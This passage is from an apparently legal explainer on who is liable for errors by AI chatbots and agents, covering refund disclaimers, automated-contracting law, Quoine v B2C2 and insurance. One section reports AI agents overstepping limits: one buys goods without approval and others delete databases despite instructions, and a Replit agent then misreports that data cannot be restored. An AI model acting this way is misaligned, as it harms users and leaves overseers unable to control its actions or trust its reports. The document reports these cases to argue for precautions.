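In the Munich case, the judges said that the dispute was about the answer, not the search terms. The search included the word "scam", which might seem to have prompted the accusation, but Google could hardly have blamed the user for a word that its own autocomplete had suggested.

### One refund answer in three designs

Suppose a cookery school in Leeds gives refunds only to customers who cancel at least 14 days before a course. Priya wants to book a course but may have to go into hospital around then, so she asks the school's chatbot how late she can cancel. It replies, "You can cancel up to 2 days before the course and get a full refund." She pays £300, is called into hospital, and cancels five days before the course. The school refuses a refund, citing the 14-day rule in its terms.

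In the first design, the chat window contains no warning. Priya has a strong claim under section 50, because the school told her something about its service and she took it into account when she booked. The school could argue that she should have read the terms, but Rivers's answer to Air Canada applies equally here. She asked the school directly about its own rule and had no reason to think another page would contradict the reply.

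The second design adds a line of small grey text at the bottom of the window that reads "AI can make mistakes. Please check important information." The school would argue that this line qualified the answer because the two appeared together. This argument is better than one based on unread terms, but it should still fail. The same line appears under correct answers, so Priya can't tell from it that this answer is wrong. She was also trying to check important information when she asked. No British court is known to have ruled on such a line. The school would have a stronger case if Priya had other reasons to doubt the answer, for example if the chatbot had told her "14 days" a few minutes earlier.

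In the third design, the school's software copies the refund rule from the terms and displays it directly below the answer, in text of the same size: "Refund policy: full refund if you cancel at least 14 days before the course." Priya sees "2 days" and "14 days" together. Most people would notice the contradiction and ask about it before paying £300. The school has a good argument that it qualified the answer on the same occasion, and Priya would struggle to show that she reasonably relied on the chatbot's version.

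Priya could still win in some circumstances. If the chatbot had written, "As a new customer, you can cancel up to 2 days before the course", she might reasonably have read this as an exception to the rule below it. Under the 2015 Act, a court must give an ambiguous consumer term the meaning that favours the consumer. The layout also matters. In *ACCC v TPG* (2013), Australia's High Court held that an internet provider's advertisements were misleading because of their dominant message, even though less prominent text gave the full terms. A refund rule that Priya could see only by scrolling down on her phone would give the school much less protection.

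The third design depends on the software finding the right rule, so the school should display the rule's original text, not a paraphrase by the language model. But if the school can reliably display the right rule, it could also leave out the generated answer and show Priya only the rule. A customer misled by either of the other designs could argue that showing only the rule was an easy precaution that the school failed to take.

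## AI agents that buy, book and promise

A cookery school can protect Priya by showing its refund rule beside the chatbot's answer, so that she reads the rule before she pays. But the rule doesn't help her if the school's system cancels her booking by mistake. Many companies now use AI agents that issue refunds, change reservations and place orders, and some customers shop with their own agents.

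The reasoning for attributing a chatbot's statements to a company applies to AI agents with little change. The Hamm judges held that a chatbot's answer is the company's because the company controls the chatbot, so a cancellation by the same system should be the company's too.

Reliance and fault matter less. Suppose a hotel's agent confuses two guests with the same surname and cancels a room that one of them has paid for. Moffatt had to prove reasonable reliance on a false statement, but this guest only has to show that the hotel promised her a room and did not provide it. In common-law countries, a business that breaks a contract generally has to pay damages however careful it was, so testing records that might defeat a negligence claim would not help the hotel. (German law requires fault for damages but presumes it, so the hotel would have to prove that it was not to blame.)

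It is harder to decide what happens when an agent makes a contract that its user did not want.

### Contracts that nobody read

American legislators addressed who is responsible for contracts made by software long before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999, is now law in every US state except New York. Its section 14 covers contracts made by "electronic agents", meaning software that acts without a person reviewing each step. The name is misleading, because the official commentary describes such software as a tool and holds whoever uses it responsible for the results.

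Minnesota's version, in Minnesota Statutes' *Automated Transactions* (2025), allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or read the terms. It also allows an electronic agent to form a contract with a person. Under the statute, ordinary contract law determines the terms.

If a florist's ordering software buys 500 roses overnight from a wholesaler's sales software, the florist can't get out of the contract by saying that nobody read the order. But if the florist wanted only 50, section 14 does not help either side, and a court has to apply the general law of mistake.

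Under section 10 of the uniform Act, a customer who types 11 instead of 1 when ordering through a company's software can undo the order if the software gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error, she tells the company promptly, and she has not benefited from the goods. The florist cannot use this rule because it covers errors made by an individual, not errors made by her software.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) went further in July 2024 with its Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that has no legal force until a legislature enacts it. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with a guide that describes automated systems as tools "with no independent will or legal personality". The Model Law expressly covers systems whose output is not fully predictable.

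Under article 7, the parties can agree in advance how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they have not, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and a court cannot refuse to attribute it solely because the outcome was unexpected. According to the guide, courts should look for the person with the strongest link to the action, considering factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. This is broader than the Hamm control test and works better when a company has bought a chatbot it cannot adjust, because the company still deployed the chatbot and benefits from it.

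Under Article 10, a party that breaks a legal rule cannot escape the consequences solely because it used an automated system. California's AB 316 is similar.

The Model Law separates attribution from liability. Article 7 attributes the cancellation of the room to the hotel, and national contract law determines what the hotel owes. The Model Law does not cover a false answer that leads to no contract, such as the concert hall's wrong advice about parking.

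It is unclear how many countries have adopted the Model Law. A September 2026 overview by UNCITRAL (2026) lists enactments of its other model laws but has no column for this one. In May 2026, Mauritius recognised contracts formed through "automated message systems" in its *Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026* (Parliament of Mauritius, 2026). That phrase comes from a 2005 UN convention, so the amendment may be based more on the convention than on the Model Law.

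Businesses can also settle these questions by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains standard terms being drafted for the European Law Institute, which had not approved them as of the May 2026 version.

### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

The leading case on mistakes between automated systems is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and also traded on it. B2C2, an English company, traded on the exchange with its own software.

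In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed Quoine's own orders. The program lost access to outside prices, and offers on Quoine's exchange became scarce. Six days later, the exchange's software calculated that two traders who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it. The software bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's offer of about 10 bitcoin per ether, when the market rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 received 3,092.5 bitcoin for ether worth roughly 12 bitcoin.

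Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades. B2C2 sued for breach of contract, relying on a term that made completed orders irreversible. Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the two buyers were mistaken about the price and B2C2 knew or should have known it.

A court would ordinarily ask what the seller, B2C2, knew when it made the deal, as the English court did with the buyer in the hare-skin case. But no one at B2C2 knew the deal was happening, so the majority in Singapore looked at what the software's programmer knew, from the time he programmed it until the contract was made. The test was whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept the offer, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that.

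The programmer was Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2. His software needed at least one price, so he had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin in case the exchange had too few offers. The trial judge found that he did this mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Boonen had not thought about borrowers whom the exchange might force to buy, and he learned of the fault only after the trades. B2C2 therefore did not have the necessary knowledge. The majority also held that the buyers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contracts.

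Four of the five judges formed the majority, according to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020). Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought, and such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

The majority had good reason for its approach, because both sides had chosen to let software trade for them without reserving a right to check the deals, and professional traders need to know that a completed trade will stand. But the approach can protect a windfall that no honest buyer or seller would have expected to keep. Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik had criticised the trial judgment because they thought it unrealistic to treat a programmer as knowing about a mistake that happened after the program was written. The majority answered that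 a programmer only has to foresee the type of mistake.

### What Quoine leaves open for language models

The majority stressed that B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning it always produced the same output from the same input. The programmer's reasons for writing the rule behind an offer could therefore explain much about that offer. A language model has no such rule for any particular offer. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* examines how Singapore's rules on mistake might apply to such systems.

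Suppose a hotel's AI sales agent offers a £300 suite for £3, and a traveller's shopping agent accepts while she is asleep. If she had seen the price herself, the hotel could escape the contract under the hare-skin rule, because she would have known the price was a mistake. But a court that followed *Quoine* literally would ask what the shopping agent's developer knew, and the developer had probably never heard of the hotel. The traveller would then keep the suite because she had delegated the purchase.

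Article 8 of the Model Law, which is optional for countries that adopt the rest, offers another solution. The traveller could not rely on the offer if the hotel could not reasonably have expected its agent to make it, and she knew or should have known this. She would argue that the hotel could have expected it because everyone expects language models to make mistakes. The hotel could reply, more persuasively, that the article concerns the particular action, and that expecting some errors is different from expecting a suite for £3. That reply would fail if the agent had done the same thing the week before and the hotel had left it running.

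The second condition raises the *Quoine* problem again, because nobody on the traveller's side saw the price. UNCITRAL considered adding a rule for determining a user's state of mind, perhaps from the system's design and the circumstances in which the user started it, but left the matter to judges. A court could sensibly ask what a reasonable person would have thought on seeing the offer. Otherwise a buyer who used software to look for obvious pricing errors would be better protected than one who found them herself.

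### Why software is not a legal agent

Software that sells hotel rooms is not the hotel's legal agent, as an employee doing the same job would be, because agency requires the consent of both sides. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, conclude that current language-model agents cannot give genuine consent. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law reaches the same result, describing computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

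Treating software as a legal agent could give companies a new defence. Suppose a garden centre instructs its AI sales agent to offer discounts of up to 10%, and it takes 30% off a £400 mower. If the software is a tool, the garden centre itself has offered the mower for £280. It can get out of the deal only by showing that the customer should have realised the price was a mistake, which is difficult when £280 could be a sale price. If the software were a legal agent, the garden centre could also argue that the software had exceeded its authority, a milder form of the separate-entity defence.

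Apparent authority would usually defeat that argument. A customer can hold a shop to a discount promised by a human assistant if assistants commonly give such discounts, unless she knew that this assistant lacked permission. A court could apply the same test to software without calling it a legal agent. The Hangzhou court ruled out agency but still considered whether Liang had good reason to rely on the chatbot's promise.

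The test would give courts a practical way to sort promises. A customer can reasonably believe that a garden centre's chatbot may discount a mower, but not that it may sell the greenhouse the centre trades from. The test also shows companies what sort of notice might work. A message beside the offer could say, "Our assistant cannot agree discounts. A member of staff will confirm the price." The customer would then know exactly which statements not to rely on.

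Scholars disagree about how much further to take agency law. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that the law should treat AI programs as risky agents without intentions and judge the people and companies behind them by objective standards of behaviour. Gabison and Xian apply the rules on choosing and supervising staff, under which a company could be liable for negligent selection if it chose an unsuitable AI agent, or for negligent supervision if it failed to monitor the agent. Gabison and Xian think negligent supervision is the more likely basis for a claim if the agent passes tasks on to other AI agents.

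Desai and Riedl object to applying agency law directly to AI agents. The law controls human agents partly through incentives and penalties, which Desai and Riedl consider a poor way to manage software. They also worry that treating software as a representative of humans helps those who claim that software is or will become conscious. They would instead use agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve, such as how to stop an agent from exceeding its authority.

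The dispute makes little practical difference for a company's own sales or service agent. Under the rule that users answer for their tools, the agent's acts already count as the company's, and a court can ask whether the company chose and monitored the software carefully without treating the software as an employee.

Agency law is more useful when an AI agent works for a consumer. Suppose a shopping agent recommends a £90 kettle over an equally good £60 one because the seller of the £90 kettle pays the agent's provider a commission. A human agent who did this secretly would breach the duty of loyalty, which requires an agent to put the principal's interests first. Desai and Riedl find that current computer science has no counterpart to this duty and want developers to build one into their systems. Because software cannot owe a legal duty but the company providing it can, a court or legislature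 could treat that company as the consumer's agent.

Visa and OpenAI have announced a partnership to build personal agents that make purchases. Schneier on Security's *AI and Liability*, which repeats the argument by Schneier and Sanders, raises the question of whether Visa will take responsibility when such an agent buys something the customer does not want.

### How action changes the cost of an error

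A customer loses nothing if she ignores a false answer, but she may not get the chance to ignore it when an agent acts on its own error. The figures below are invented for illustration, although the loss per error is close to the damages awarded in Moffatt.

| | Chatbot that only answers | Agent that also acts |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Errors, at 0.5% | 500 | 500 |
| Errors that cause a loss | 50, because 10% of users rely on the answer | 500, because the agent carries out every one |
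| Loss per error | $650 | $650 |
| Total loss | $32,500 | $325,000 |

The system is equally accurate in both columns. The loss is ten times higher only because no customer has a chance to catch an error before it takes effect.

The table probably exaggerates the difference somewhat. A customer may notice a wrong booking within minutes, when the confirmation arrives, and the company may be able to cancel it for free, whereas a passenger given a false answer about refunds may discover the error only after flying home. Some of an agent's mistakes also favour the customer. If the agent pays a refund the customer was not entitled to, the company loses money first and has to decide whether to ask for it back.

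However, the table is based on the assumption that errors are spread evenly. One wrong instruction about a popular flight could affect hundreds of passengers in a single afternoon, before anyone at the airline reads a complaint.

A confirmation step can remove much of the extra loss. If the agent shows each customer what it is about to do and customers catch 80% of the errors, 100 errors remain and the loss falls to $65,000. If the company also requires an employee to approve any transaction that could cost more than $200, the loss falls to at most $20,000, assuming employees catch the larger errors. An agent with both safeguards would cost less than the chatbot that only answers questions.

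### Who pays within the supply chain

The deployer usually has to pay the customer first and then try to recover the money from its supplier. The Model Law does not govern that recovery. UNCITRAL's guide states that attributing an action to the system's user, here the deployer, does not affect any claim the user may have over the system's design or operation.

How much the deployer can recover from the supplier depends largely on their contract. Several large AI developers give business customers an indemnity, or promise to cover losses, for copyright claims, but this doesn't cover the losses from 500 wrong bookings. Software contracts also often cap the supplier's liability at one year's fees. If the deployer pays $40,000 a year and loses $325,000, such a cap leaves it with at least $285,000 of the loss, even if the supplier was entirely to blame.

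Gabison and Xian explain that suppliers resist wider promises because they cannot anticipate everything their customers will do with an agent and don't want to accept a risk they cannot measure. But the deployer may be unable to detect or repair a defect in the agent. Gabison and Xian conclude that the supplier and deployer should divide the risk by contract, after courts and legislators have clarified who is liable when there is no contract. In a workable division, the supplier would pay for faults in the software and its configuration, and the deployer would pay for wrong policies and excessive permissions.

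The contract should also cover changes to the underlying model. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* gives the example of an investment fund whose supplier upgrades a model. The fund's results could shift without setting off any alert, because no individual component is broken. A hotel could have the same problem if its booking agent passed every test in March and the developer replaced the model in April. The hotel needs advance notice of such a change and time to test the agent again.

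Sometimes an injured person can sue the supplier directly. In *Mobley v. Workday*, in a federal trial court in California, Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's recruitment software and was rejected every time. He alleges that the software discriminated based on race, age and disability. Workday argued that it was not his potential employer and only supplied software.

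In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss Mobley's main claims against Workday. American discrimination statutes apply to employers' agents as well as employers, and Mobley had alleged that employers delegated part of their hiring decisions to Workday. According to the complaint, Workday's software recommended some candidates and rejected others, instead of mechanically applying the employers' criteria. On that reasoning, the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort applications would not be an agent.

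The legal agent in this case is Workday, the company. Lin did not hold that its software was an agent, so the ruling fits the general rule that only a legal person can be an agent. The ruling also does not excuse the employers.

The decision offers limited guidance for other suppliers because it interprets particular statutes and Lin assumed that Mobley's allegations were true. In May 2025, she let the age claim proceed on a preliminary basis for a nationwide group of applicants aged 40 and over. As of December 2026, no court was known to have decided whether the software discriminated. A supplier whose agent wrongly rejects airline refunds also performs a task for its client, but the passenger's contract is still with the airline. The passenger would need a separate legal basis for suing the supplier, such as negligence, and would then face the limits on claims for pure economic loss.

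### What insurance may not cover

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI, drafted by the data company Verisk, to general liability policies. These policies mainly cover injury, property damage and wrongs such as defamation, so the exclusions could leave a company uninsured if its chatbot defames someone. They matter less for the cancelled hotel room, because general liability policies do not usually cover that kind of financial loss anyway.

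A company more often insures against such losses through a professional liability policy, which covers mistakes in its services. The American insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an exclusion that would remove coverage under these policies for claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI. Read literally, the exclusion could apply even if an employee caused the loss by relying on an AI-written summary.

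In 2025, Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering a specialist policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses from underperforming AI tools. It pays if a tool performs worse than the insurer expected at the start. If a chatbot had always made errors in 0.5% of conversations, the policy might therefore not cover the losses in the table. It might pay if the error rate rose from 0.5% to 3%.

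Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* that a company also has to prove what its system did. They would check three things for each use of AI: whether the system had enforceable limits, whether the records are enough to reconstruct the loss, and whether the company has insurance that covers it. If any of these is missing, the company may still bear a risk it believes it has passed on.

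### Agents that exceed their instructions

In February 2025, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's agent, Operator, to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen for $31, including delivery, without asking for approval, although Fowler had only wanted it to search.

The shop received an ordinary order from Fowler's account and had no reason to suspect that he had not approved it. Under the Model Law, the purchase would count as Fowler's, and article 8 would not release him because the shop could not have known of the error. European consumers can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days, but not if it is food that spoils quickly. Fowler's better complaint was therefore against OpenAI, which had designed Operator to ask before buying.

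Agents with access to business systems can do much more damage. In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted software investor Jason Lemkin's live database, although he had told it to change nothing. It then falsely told him that he could not restore the data. Leung and colleagues describe a similar incident at the company PocketOS in 2026. A coding agent, reportedly running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had instructions not to touch the live systems, but it found an access key with broad permissions and used it to delete the database and its backups. Both agents were technically able to do what they had been told not to do.

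### The precautions that rulings reward

Precautions can reduce errors, defeat some negligence claims and make a fine less likely, but they do not remove strict liability for a broken contract.

A deployer should first limit what its agent can do. An instruction is not enough, as the PocketOS agent showed. Leung and colleagues give a low score to any restriction that exists only in a policy or a prompt if the system can still take the forbidden action. Desai and Riedl explain that an agent usually acts through interfaces that belong to other companies or departments and accept only certain requests. If the garden centre's payment system rejects every discount above 10%, the sales agent cannot apply a larger one. But the agent can still write "30% off" in the chat, so the payment system should also generate the price that the customer sees.

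The company should then test the system, starting with the questions customers are most likely to ask. The Hamm judges expected a clinic to foresee questions about its doctors' qualifications, and an airline can just as easily foresee questions about refunds. The company should ask each question in several wordings, including leading ones, and repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model. If the system is an agent, the company should run it on a copy of the booking system and check the bookings themselves, because the Replit incident shows that an agent's own report is not good evidence of what it did.

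Logs let a company prove what happened. Leung and colleagues list what a useful record contains besides the conversation: the instructions, the documents the system retrieved, the model version, the tools and access rights it used, and any approvals. The company should also record why it chose particular settings. B2C2 won partly because Boonen could explain a fallback price that looked like a trap, whereas Air Canada could not even tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it had. Logs can also help the other side, such as by showing that the company ignored 40 earlier complaints about the same error.

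Many businesses do not seem ready for AI agents. In a poll reported in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, 88% of finance professionals said they had no working governance framework for them. The respondents volunteered through LinkedIn, so the figure may not represent the industry. The same paper's review of regulatory filings found that only 24 of 75 large American money managers that disclosed using AI reported a formal policy on governing it.

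Customers also need a way to correct errors before and after the agent acts. A confirmation screen lets them catch errors beforehand, and in most of the United States it also prevents them from using section 10 to undo an order because of their own typing mistakes. To correct errors afterward, a company needs an address that someone reads and an employee who can reverse a transaction. A court is unlikely to be impressed if an error spreads faster than the company can correct it. Google was still asking the Munich publishers for information more than three weeks after their first email.

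The last precaution is to pay promptly when the company is clearly wrong. Desai and Riedl mention that when software at the online company Medvi sometimes quoted customers the wrong price, the company's head honoured the quotes and kept testing the software to prevent more errors. If Air Canada had paid Moffatt the full $880, it would have spent $68 more than the tribunal awarded, and hardly anyone would have heard of the dispute.
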